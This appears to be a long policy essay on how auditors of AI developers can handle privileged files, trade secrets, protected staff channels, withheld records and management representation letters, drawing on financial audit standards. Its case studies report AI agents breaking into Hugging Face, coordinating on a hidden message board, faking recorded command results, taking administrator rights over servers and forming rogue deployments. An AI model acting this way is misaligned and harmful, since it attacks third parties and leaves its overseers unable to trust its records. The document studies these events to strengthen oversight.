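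The developer could not reasonably refuse to disclose the facts. The Supreme Court noted in *Upjohn* that the privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts, so an employee cannot decline to describe an event merely because he has also described it to a lawyer. In the hypothetical case of the engineer who thought a ticket's severity was too low, the law firm can withhold its interview notes and memorandum. The auditor can still get the alert, the ticket's edit history and the manager's messages, which all existed before the lawyers arrived, and can ask the engineer what he saw. The developer should give the auditor a list of the documents it withholds, with the date, author and general subject of each and the ground for withholding it.

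This substitute is less reliable, because memories fade and witnesses leave. Asking the law firm to summarise its interviews aloud could waive legal protection. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), a federal court in Florida found that a law firm had waived protection over interview notes by reading their substance to the regulator. Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by separating the work at the start, so that engineers write an ordinary review of what failed and how to fix it, which the auditor can read, and lawyers write separate advice on liability. A developer that has only the lawyers' version chose that arrangement. These rules are American, and other systems differ. In EU competition investigations, for example, a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not privileged.

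### Trade secrets and the auditor's own security

Incident transcripts may show how a developer trains its models or how to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so the company shows it to outside evaluators who can report their conclusions without publishing everything. This arrangement works only if the evaluators keep the unpublished information confidential.

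In August, METR (2026) published an account of two of its own security incidents. METR sorts its data into four categories, and the most sensitive includes AI companies' internal incidents, model architectures, training processes and release dates. In one of the two incidents, in March, a METR researcher without access to sensitive data ran an application on a personal server. A flaw silently turned off the login, and an attacker stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and the credits were free.

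In May, attackers tried to break into METR's public systems and to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished data, and someone had accidentally put outputs from sensitive models in the viewer's database. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes that the attackers never discovered it and that nobody reached sensitive data in either incident.

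METR's investigation is the main source for this, although an outside security firm validated its findings on the March theft. The misplaced data is more worrying for a developer. In February, METR had already described elaborate precautions, including six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames for unreleased models and a log of near-misses, and had warned its staff that even denying access to a model can reveal something. Such rules reduce mistakes, but a record that an auditor copies to its own systems is still somewhat easier to steal than one that stays with the developer.

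Auditors therefore have good reason to leave the most sensitive records on the developer's systems. For its six-week pilot at OpenAI, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that OpenAI would vet Transluce's staff and provide on-site devices, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. An auditor can detect later changes to a file by recording its digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the contents. The developer then has to keep the file for as long as someone might question the audit.

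When an auditor works on site using a laptop the developer controls, the developer can log what the auditor opens. If the auditor reads one team's complaints an hour after meeting an engineer from that team, the log may expose the engineer as a source. The contract should bar managers, lawyers and personnel staff from seeing these logs, and let security staff consult them only if they suspect a specific breach.

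A few trade secrets are hard to separate from safety information. Anthropic also keeps model architecture from METR, and a person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks. An auditor can usually judge whether staff handled an alert properly without knowing the architecture. But if the alert failed because a new design made the model's reasoning harder to monitor, the auditor needs at least some details of that design, which the developer could show to one or two vetted specialists.

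### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute over what staff may tell auditors also involved architecture. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research in their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response.

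The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Balesni argued inside OpenAI against model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal before he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the break-in. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

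On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some Signal chats were set to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing any with anyone outside the company.

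Korbak says OpenAI told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang's case instead involved an executive's inbox, which OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. She says the IT department did not remove her access when she asked. Financial Express reported that she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and immediately told the executive. She says OpenAI cited her repeated access to the inbox as its reason for firing her, but a company spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

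OpenAI says that all three researchers broke clear policies and that it has never fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had broken policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company also cited a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and said that it generally keeps employment matters private.

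OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. The public also doesn't know what the Signal messages contained, or whether OpenAI thinks any of the three was a source for The Information. Without these facts, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI punished misconduct, retaliated against critics, or did both. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni said part of him wishes it were only a badly run investigation by tired people.

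OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers wrote in an open letter that the company was developing its internal policies for the METR investigation as it went along. An outsider could settle this by reading any written instructions Korbak received. The letter also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, a request quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

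Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This claim is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with the company. But it is plausible whichever account of the dismissals is true, because staff who cannot tell what was forbidden may avoid anything close to it.

### What a protected line to the auditor would have to specify

Existing US disclosure laws do not specifically protect employees who talk to external auditors. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53 protects certain reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague who can investigate the problem. Protection for talking to an auditor would therefore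 have to come mainly from the developer's own contracts and policies.

Written permission to talk to auditors would have to name the people it covers, including contractors and former staff, and release them from conflicting confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. It also needs to set a default for what they may discuss. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, so an employee who is unsure can check the list. If employees had to get each disclosure approved, they would be telling their managers what they planned to say. The excluded categories should be narrow, and a named person at the auditor should be able to receive concerns that involve them.

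How employees communicate with auditors matters as much as what they discuss. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, but they also destroy the evidence that could clear an employee of leaking. An approved channel run by the auditor could give staff privacy and preserve that evidence, if the auditor keeps the messages and the developer cannot read them. Staff should be able to use it from their own devices and to ask for a private interview, which METR has also proposed. The auditor should warn them that a court might still order it to hand over its records.

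Developers will sometimes need to investigate a real leak. The agreement could bar their security staff from reading conversations with the auditor and have an independent reviewer read them instead. In a case like OpenAI's, the company would tell the reviewer which secret had leaked, and the reviewer would check whether any of the conversations contained it. The company would learn the answer without seeing what else its employees had told the auditor.

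Before dismissing someone who has used the channel, the developer should have to give written reasons that identify the rule and the conduct, and let a person outside the management chain review the decision. The EU directive goes further by requiring courts to presume retaliation when a whistleblower shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work. The employer must then prove that it had other, justified grounds. A developer could adopt the same rule for staff who talk to auditors. It could still dismiss employees for selling secrets, giving them to the press, or unrelated misconduct such as deliberately reading an executive's email. Because employees do not sign the audit contract, the developer should also put the promise in their employment terms so that they can enforce it themselves.

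An auditor has to protect its sources when it uses what they say. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms under which the research group Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A request for attestation could reveal to the company what someone said and, on a small team, who said it. An auditor working under such terms should first look for a ticket or log that supports the statement, and should ask the employee before taking the statement to the company.

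## Scope limitation: what an auditor must do when records are withheld

Even with coded names, intermediaries and a private channel to staff, an auditor will not see everything. A developer may refuse to hand over a law firm's file, and some records will no longer exist. Financial auditors have detailed rules for this situation, which require them to tell readers that evidence is missing. The wording is largely standard and becomes more severe as the gap becomes more serious.

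The international rules are in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow a similar standard, *AS 3105*, from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Both standards are about accounts, but the approach works for other subjects. Under ISAE 3000, the closest model for a safety audit, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must likewise qualify the conclusion, disclaim one or withdraw. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a model qualified conclusion on a company's sustainability report.

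### What counts as a scope limitation

ISA 705 defines a limitation on scope as an inability to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence. Withholding one document is therefore not always a limitation. If a developer withholds its law firm's chronology of an incident, but the auditor can establish the same facts from alerts, tickets and interviews, the auditor has the evidence it needs and can give a clean opinion.

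The standard gives three sources of limitation:

- Circumstances outside the company's control, such as a government's indefinite seizure of its records. Police might take a developer's servers after a break-in, for example.
- The nature or timing of the auditor's work. An auditor of accounts may start too late to watch staff count the stock. A safety auditor who starts in October may find that software deleted June's alerts after ninety days.
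- Management. A company may stop its auditor from asking customers to confirm what they owe, and a developer could similarly forbid contact with its hotline provider.

Deleted alerts could also fall under the last of these, since management chose the ninety-day retention period. Under the PCAOB's rules on evidence about uncertain matters, such as the likely outcome of a lawsuit, the auditor should qualify or disclaim an opinion if evidence existed but is unavailable because of the company's record retention policies or restrictions imposed by management. A developer therefore can't avoid a modified opinion by showing that it deleted the records on schedule.

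The source of a limitation still matters, because a refusal by management can itself be evidence. An executive's refusal to show a log may reveal more about the people who run the company than a power failure that wipes it. ISA 705 notes that such a refusal can affect the auditor's view of the risk of fraud and of whether to continue the audit. American rules are stricter, in that the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when restrictions imposed by the client significantly limit the audit.

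Agreeing on a narrow scope in advance is different from withholding records. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor can report on a company's balance sheet alone without a scope limitation, as long as the auditor can see all the information behind it. A developer could similarly commission an audit only of how fast it answers complaints. If the auditor sees every complaint, it can give a clean opinion on response times without investigating whether any complaint was true.

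A narrow scope can hide as much from readers as a withheld file can. A developer might ask for an opinion on "all complaints handled by the compliance team", knowing that lawyers handled the serious ones. The auditor could see every record within that scope and give a clean opinion that misleads almost everyone who reads it. ISAE 3000 offers some protection because it requires an engagement to have a rational purpose. The auditor should also state the exclusion in the first lines of its report.

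Before an auditor takes the job, *ISA 210*, the standard on agreeing the terms of an audit, requires management to agree to supply all relevant information and give unrestricted access to staff. If management proposes terms so restrictive that the auditor expects to disclaim an opinion, the auditor must not accept the work as an audit unless a law requires it. ICAEW's *Agreeing the terms of audit engagements*, guidance from a British accountants' professional body, says the auditor should decline. Without this rule, a developer could hire an auditor, show it nothing, and still tell customers that an audit was under way.

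### From a refusal to an opinion

Suppose the developer agrees to full access, but halfway through the audit its chief lawyer refuses to release some files. Under ISA 705, an auditor who thinks the refusal will probably affect the opinion must first ask management to lift it. The request is worth making even if the lawyer seems determined to refuse, because the auditor may need only dates and investigators' names from the files.

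If management still refuses, the auditor must look for other ways to get the evidence. The auditor must also tell the board, which may not have known about the refusal, unless every director also helps run the company. The auditor has to show the directors the planned wording of any modified opinion so they can dispute the facts or supply more information. Reading that wording may persuade them more quickly than another request for the files.

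If the evidence is still missing, the auditor must judge whether any undetected errors could be material and, if so, whether they could also be pervasive. Errors are pervasive if they are not confined to specific parts of the accounts, if they affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if they concern disclosures fundamental to readers' understanding. For a safety claim, one missing file could mean a pervasive error goes undetected if the file concerned the only serious incident of the year.

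| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence of errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion (the accounts or claim are wrong as a whole) |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Both standards regulate the wording closely. An auditor who qualifies an opinion because evidence is missing must write "except for the possible effects" of the matter described. Phrases such as "subject to" are too weak and are not allowed. The PCAOB also rejects an opinion worded as "except for" the limitation itself. Readers need to know that the accounts might be wrong, not only that the auditor's work was restricted. The auditor must explain the limitation in its own report rather than leave this to the client.

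If the possible errors are pervasive and management caused the limitation, ISA 705 requires the auditor to withdraw where this is practicable and legal, and otherwise to disclaim an opinion. An auditor that has nearly finished may complete what it can, disclaim an opinion, and then withdraw. Before withdrawing, it must tell the board about any errors it found that would have changed its opinion. It may also have a duty to explain its withdrawal to regulators or the company's owners.

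A disclaimer also changes the rest of the report. The auditor writes that the company engaged it to audit the accounts, not that it audited them. It cannot add a clean opinion on one part of the accounts, because readers might be reassured by that part and overlook the disclaimer. For the same reason, the PCAOB tells auditors who disclaim not to list the procedures they carried out. A safety evaluator's report with fifty pages on successful tests and one paragraph on missing incident logs would create the same risk.

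An auditor also cannot use a disclaimer to avoid giving bad news. If it already has good evidence that the accounts are materially wrong, it must say so, even if other evidence is missing.

### What gives a disclaimer force

A disclaimer creates serious problems for a listed company. In the United States, the company must file audited accounts every year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept a disclaimer in place of an opinion. The company has therefore in effect missed its deadline, and its stock exchange may eventually delist it. Many loan agreements require accounts with a clean opinion, so lenders may be able to demand early repayment. Changing auditors also attracts attention, because the company must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the old auditor.

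No comparable rule requires frontier AI developers to obtain a clean safety opinion before releasing a model. A disclaimer might bring a few days of bad press, but the withheld file might help a plaintiff win a lawsuit. A developer that weighs these risks will be most willing to accept a disclaimer when the file is most damaging, which is when readers most need the auditor to see it.

A disclaimer will influence a developer only if someone needs a clean opinion and can respond when the auditor doesn't give one. A bank that buys access to a model could reserve the right to end its contract if the auditor issues a disclaimer. An insurer could refuse cover for incidents, or a regulator could treat the disclaimer as grounds for its own investigation. Developers could also bind themselves, for instance by promising not to release a more capable model until an auditor has given an opinion. The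 auditor must also be free to publish the disclaimer, or at least send it to the people who rely on the audit. Otherwise, the developer could avoid these consequences by quietly ending the engagement and hiring another auditor.

### An invented example: 6 of 40 files

In this invented case, a developer received 40 safety complaints last year. It claims that an independent investigator examined each one and gave the complainant a written decision within 60 days. The auditor decides that the claim would be materially wrong if three or more complaints were not handled this way, or if even one complaint about the release of a model was not. The auditor reads 34 files and finds nothing wrong. Lawyers handled the other six complaints, and the developer withholds those files as privileged. Management still refuses to release them, and the board supports the refusal.

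The 34 good files are a poor guide to the six withheld ones. The developer sent those six to lawyers because it expected legal trouble, so they are probably the files most likely to contain failures. If the developer had picked the six at random, the auditor could reasonably rely on the other 34. With three bad files among the 40, the chance that all three would land in a random six is (6 × 5 × 4) / (40 × 39 × 38), or about 0.2%.

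The auditor therefore needs other evidence about the six. It can get the dates and subjects from the hotline provider, ask the complainants for their decision letters, and interview the people who investigated. The opinion depends on what this turns up:

| What the auditor establishes | What could still be wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All six complaints met the developer's standard | Nothing material | Clean opinion |
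| Four met it; the other two are unresolved, and neither concerns a release | Two failures at most, below the threshold of three | Clean opinion |
| Two met it; the other four are unresolved, all from one team, and none concerns a release | Up to four failures, or 10% of the complaints, confined to one team | Qualified opinion |
| Nothing about how the developer handled the six, which include every complaint about a release | The handling of all the complaints that matter most to readers | Withdrawal or disclaimer |
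| Three of the six had no independent investigator | The claim is wrong in at least three cases | Qualified or adverse opinion, because of known errors |

The same six files can lead to very different opinions. In the qualified case, the auditor would write that the claim is fairly stated except for the possible effects of four complaints from one team, and explain that it could not find out who had investigated them or when. An auditor following the American standard might disclaim an opinion even in this case, because the developer imposed the limit.

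These results would be the same even if the withheld files were all privileged. But the developer's reason for withholding them can make the auditor doubt the rest of the evidence. Suppose an investigator tells the auditor that the developer gave the six files to lawyers only after learning that an audit was coming. The auditor would then have to ask whether the other 34 files are genuine and whether there were only 40 complaints. These doubts affect the whole claim being audited, so the auditor would probably disclaim an opinion or withdraw, even if it had established the facts of all but one complaint.

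### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how such limits arise in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms in unusual detail. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days at the end of July, then invited them back for two more visits in August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

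Accounts disagree about which dates the investigators could examine. Greenblatt (2026) gave 7 to 13 July in a summary posted the day after the report, but the report states that OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The confusion probably arose because nearly all the evidence is from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped the agents' earlier message board by switching to a new server installation. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from the days in between.

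The agreement allowed seven questions:

- Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the hacking test itself contribute to their behaviour? OpenAI asked for this question.

The investigators could not assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes, and the agents' continued attack on its infrastructure after 13 July.

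In audit terms, most of these exclusions are a narrow scope agreed in advance, and an investigator who respects them has nothing to disclaim. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, and neither the investigators nor, according to OpenAI, its own researchers could query it. The investigators could answer the seven questions from transcripts, but they would have needed to run the model to find out what the agents would have done in other circumstances. This would have been a serious scope limitation if one of the exclusions had not already put that question outside the agreed scope.

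#### How the evidence grew

OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data were. They then proposed that OpenAI give them broader data, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to have them continue with the existing data.

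During the second visit, the investigators checked their transcripts against the message board. They took 100 random messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and collected 1,196 transcripts. The investigators estimate that the final set of about 1,300 covers a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

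This was close to the procedure in ISA 705. The investigators identified a gap, asked OpenAI to close it, and prepared to tell readers if the company did not.

#### What an auditor would have concluded

A financial auditor would still have had a problem with the final evidence, because for the first 11 of the 18 days in scope the investigators had only one transcript and OpenAI's own statements. This gap probably has little effect on their account of the attack on Hugging Face, which began with stolen credentials on 10 July. It matters much more to any account of how the agents learned to cooperate, because the June transcript shows that they were already using a message board. An auditor might give a qualified opinion on the attack, but could not give one on how the cooperation began.

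The question about concealment is harder still, because agents had faked some of the recorded commands or their results in more than 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests. By 19 July they also had administrator rights over the servers that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board significantly, and found no successful attempt to rewrite a transcript afterwards, but they cannot rule out either. The people who keep a company's books can falsify them too, so auditors seek evidence from outside the company. Hugging Face's logs could provide such evidence about the attack, but not about what the agents wrote to one another.

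The investigators also lacked the time to read the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attackers were copies of the same model. One analysis agent omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. The investigators saw no specific case of the agents lying to them but could not rule it out. Under ISA 705, this would be a limitation arising from the nature or timing of the work, and any errors could affect the whole report.

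#### Critics and the authors' own caveats

Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, called the July investigation "not exactly a complete study", citing the six days on site and the reliance on AI agents. In discussing OpenAI's later arrangements with evaluators, it also argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what outsiders examine. The same objection can be made about the July investigation, because OpenAI set the dates and could refuse any question.

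OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. These redactions limit what readers can check, but they are not a scope limitation because the investigators had seen the material. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts. Auditors routinely let clients correct facts in a draft, but influence over emphasis would be more worrying.

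Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This pressure affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and for letting outsiders in during its own investigation.

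It would be unfair to fault the investigators for not meeting an audit standard, because they never claimed to meet one. They called their work an investigation, and OpenAI had announced a "third-party assessment" of the models' behaviour, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day, made claims about the incident that an auditor could have checked, but the investigators did not see it in advance, and checking it was outside their scope. Under a rule like the one in *ISA 210*, they could not have called their work an audit of OpenAI's account, but they could still have done it under another name. If they had refused, the public would know less about the incident.

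### The Frontier Risk Report pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the source of the catalogue of 44 incidents, covers four companies from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

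The agreements gave companies no right to approve the public report, which METR describes as an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, a company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise any of that information.

Under audit rules, a company's silent exit from the pilot would be the most serious problem. An auditor that withdraws must first report the errors it has found to the board, and a listed company must announce a change of auditor. A silent exit leaves no public trace. If six companies join such a pilot and two leave after seeing the evaluator's findings, the published report may be accurate about each of the remaining four, but readers will think the industry is safer than it is. Outsiders can't tell from METR's report whether a fifth company joined and left. METR could fix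 this by publishing a list of participants at the start and reporting any departures, much as public registries of clinical trials reveal trials whose sponsors never published the results.

Like the Hugging Face investigation, the pilot has a redaction summary statement, which assures readers that no company redacted anything else important to METR's conclusions. METR calls such a statement "qualified" if it mentions an important redaction. METR uses the term to warn readers about evidence it had but could not publish, whereas an auditor qualifies an opinion to warn them about evidence the auditor never had. If a company had withheld its incident log from METR altogether, there would have been nothing to redact, and the statement could still have been clean.

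METR decided which redactions were important, and admits that this was subjective. Companies removed several interesting details that supported its main points, and these redactions did not trigger a qualified statement. METR also writes that it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it needed good working relationships. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An audit firm that admitted this would face questions about its independence. Audit firms have similar incentives because their clients pay their fees, but they seldom describe the effect on their reports so openly.

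METR never presented the pilot as an audit. The companies had not made a common claim for METR to check, and there are no agreed criteria for how much risk of a rogue deployment is acceptable. In the titles in its *Updates*, a list of its publications up to November 2026, METR describes its work at AI companies as reviews, evaluations, investigations and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and no title uses the word "audit". METR also wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

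## Management representations: when the auditor relies on the developer's word

Even if a developer grants every request, the auditor can't be sure of having asked for everything it needed. Financial auditors have the same problem, and they address it partly by having the company's leaders confirm in writing that they have withheld nothing relevant. These statements are called management representations, and the auditor usually receives them together in a representation letter at the end of the audit.

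### Who signs the letter, and what it covers

The international standard on these letters is ISA 580. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009) adopted it for Britain and Ireland with a few additions. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow a similar standard, AS 2805, in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*.

Under both standards, the managers who are responsible for the accounts and know the facts sign the letter, normally the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The British edition adds that the board should give the representations critical to the audit. At an AI developer, the head of safety would probably have to sign too, because a chief executive who sees only a half-page summary knows little about individual incidents. A director should sign any statement about complaints against executives.

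ISA 580 requires the management representation letter to be dated as close as practicable to the auditor's report, and not after it. If a developer's leaders signed in March and the auditor reported in May, the letter would not cover an incident in April. The letter must also cover the whole period under audit, so a manager who joined halfway through must still make representations about the earlier months.

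In every letter under ISA 580, management must confirm that it has fulfilled its responsibility for preparing the accounts, that it has given the auditor all the relevant information and access they agreed on, and that the accounts reflect all transactions. A safety auditor could use the second confirmation almost unchanged and adapt the third to state that the incident log includes every incident.

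In the specimen letter attached to ISA 580, management also confirms that it has disclosed all information about allegations of fraud, or suspected fraud, affecting the accounts, whether they came from employees, former employees, analysts, regulators or others. AS 2805 has nearly the same clause but also names short sellers, investors who profit if the company's share price falls.

This is probably the closest financial auditing comes to a general duty to tell the auditor about complaints. It covers allegations, so management can't leave one out just because an investigator dismissed it. It also covers former employees, who may have left because of what they saw. But it is limited to fraud that affects the accounts, so a complaint that a manager ignored a safety alert would normally fall outside it. The PCAOB's rules on assessing risk also require American auditors to ask management earlier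 in the audit whether it has received tips or complaints about its financial reporting, including through a whistleblower programme, and how it responded.

### Why auditors need the letter but cannot rely on it

ISA 580 treats management's written representations as necessary evidence that is never sufficient on its own. The auditor has to ask management whether it withheld any documents, because the auditor cannot tell from the documents it has. But the answer comes from the people whose conduct the auditor is checking, so even if the auditor believes it, the auditor must collect as much other evidence as it would have without it.

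AS 2805 applies the same principle to withheld records. If an auditor can't carry out a check it considers necessary on a material matter, the scope of the audit is limited, even if management has given a representation about that matter. In the earlier example, a developer withheld six of its 40 complaint files as privileged. A signed statement from its chief executive that an independent investigator had examined all six would not help the auditor reach a clean opinion. Decision letters obtained from the complainants would be much more useful. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* similarly advises auditors to corroborate management's representations on important matters, for example with third-party confirmation or documents from independent sources.

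Other evidence may also contradict the letter. Suppose the chief executive of the invented developer with 31 hotline contacts signs a statement that the auditor has received every complaint from January to June. The hotline provider's log includes an anonymous report of a changed test result, but there is no file on it. Under ISA 580, the auditor must investigate. If the compliance team closed the report as too vague and told nobody, the chief executive can correct the letter, but the auditor should doubt how carefully the chief executive looked for other complaints. If nobody can explain the missing file, the auditor has to reconsider management's competence and integrity, and then the reliability of everything else management has said or supplied, including the incident log.

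If management refuses to sign, the auditor first discusses the refusal with management and reassesses its integrity. The auditor must disclaim an opinion if management won't give the core confirmations, or if the auditor distrusts management too much to rely on them. ICAEW guidance and the AUASB's Australian standard contain the same rule. Under AS 2805, which is a little more flexible, a refusal always rules out a clean opinion and ordinarily leads to a disclaimer or withdrawal, but the auditor may decide a qualified opinion is enough, depending on what is missing and why.

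If a company's leaders won't confirm that they handed everything over, the auditor can't tell which parts of the accounts any missing information would affect, and so can't confine its doubts to one part, even if the books look perfect. IFAC's *Basis for Conclusions* on the standard explains that auditors conduct an audit on the basis that management acknowledges and understands its responsibilities. The auditor no longer has that basis if management won't confirm that it has met those responsibilities.

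### What a signature adds

The best reason to require the letter, even though the auditor has to check the important facts anyway, is that people look harder before they sign something. ISA 580 makes this point about written requests in general, and lets the auditor ask management to confirm that it made suitable inquiries first. A careful chief executive would ask the heads of security, personnel and research to sign similar statements, and they would ask their own teams.

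If OpenAI's leaders had been preparing to sign a representation letter at the end of June 2026, they might have learned of the May sighting of the message board before the July break-in. But they would have had to think of asking every team about agents that communicated in unexpected ways.

A signature also identifies someone who is accountable for the statement. When a company supplies information through a shared folder or calls with its engineers, each person can truthfully say that a colleague was responsible for the rest of the information.

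The letter is probably most valuable to a safety auditor because it makes it harder for a developer to hide a failure by staying silent. Without the letter, a developer can keep quiet about a failure without lying, as long as the auditor never asks about it. Once its leaders have to confirm that they disclosed all failures known to them, they must disclose the failure, refuse to sign, or make a false statement.

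However, relying on management's word works only for failures that the signatories know about. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. It had not noticed the gap earlier, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web gave the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. During those months, an executive could have signed a false statement that the filters covered every conversation while believing it was true. An auditor would have had a better chance of finding the gap by comparing the filters' logs with the conversations.

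ISA 580 also allows management to sign "to the best of its knowledge and belief", which gives an executive who suspects bad news a reason not to investigate. In Britain, section 418 of the Companies Act 2006 addresses this problem by requiring the directors' annual report to state that, so far as each director is aware, the auditor knows of all relevant information, and that each director has taken all the steps they ought to have taken to find it. A safety letter could include the same statement about the steps taken.

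### Penalties for misleading an auditor

A dishonest executive may sign a false statement if being caught has no consequences. Financial auditors therefore benefit from laws that penalize people who lie to them.

In the United States, section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids officers and directors of listed companies, and anyone acting under their direction, to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring civil cases under the section. A related SEC rule bars directors and officers from making materially false statements to an auditor or omitting material facts. Wilful violations can be crimes, punishable for an individual by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

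Prosecutors still have to prove that the executive knowingly misled the auditors. In *United States v. Goyal* (2010), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a software company's former chief financial officer, partly because the government had not proved this.

Section 501 of the British Companies Act makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give a company's auditor information that is misleading, false or deceptive in a material particular. The maximum sentence is two years. The offence covers both spoken and written statements, so it applies to interviews as well as the representation letter. Because it includes recklessness, someone who signs without caring whether the statement is true can't plead ignorance.

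Both provisions concern audits of accounts. An executive would break them by lying to a financial auditor about revenue, but not by lying to a safety auditor about incidents. The same would be true at a company listed on a stock exchange, unless the lie about incidents also affected the accounts.

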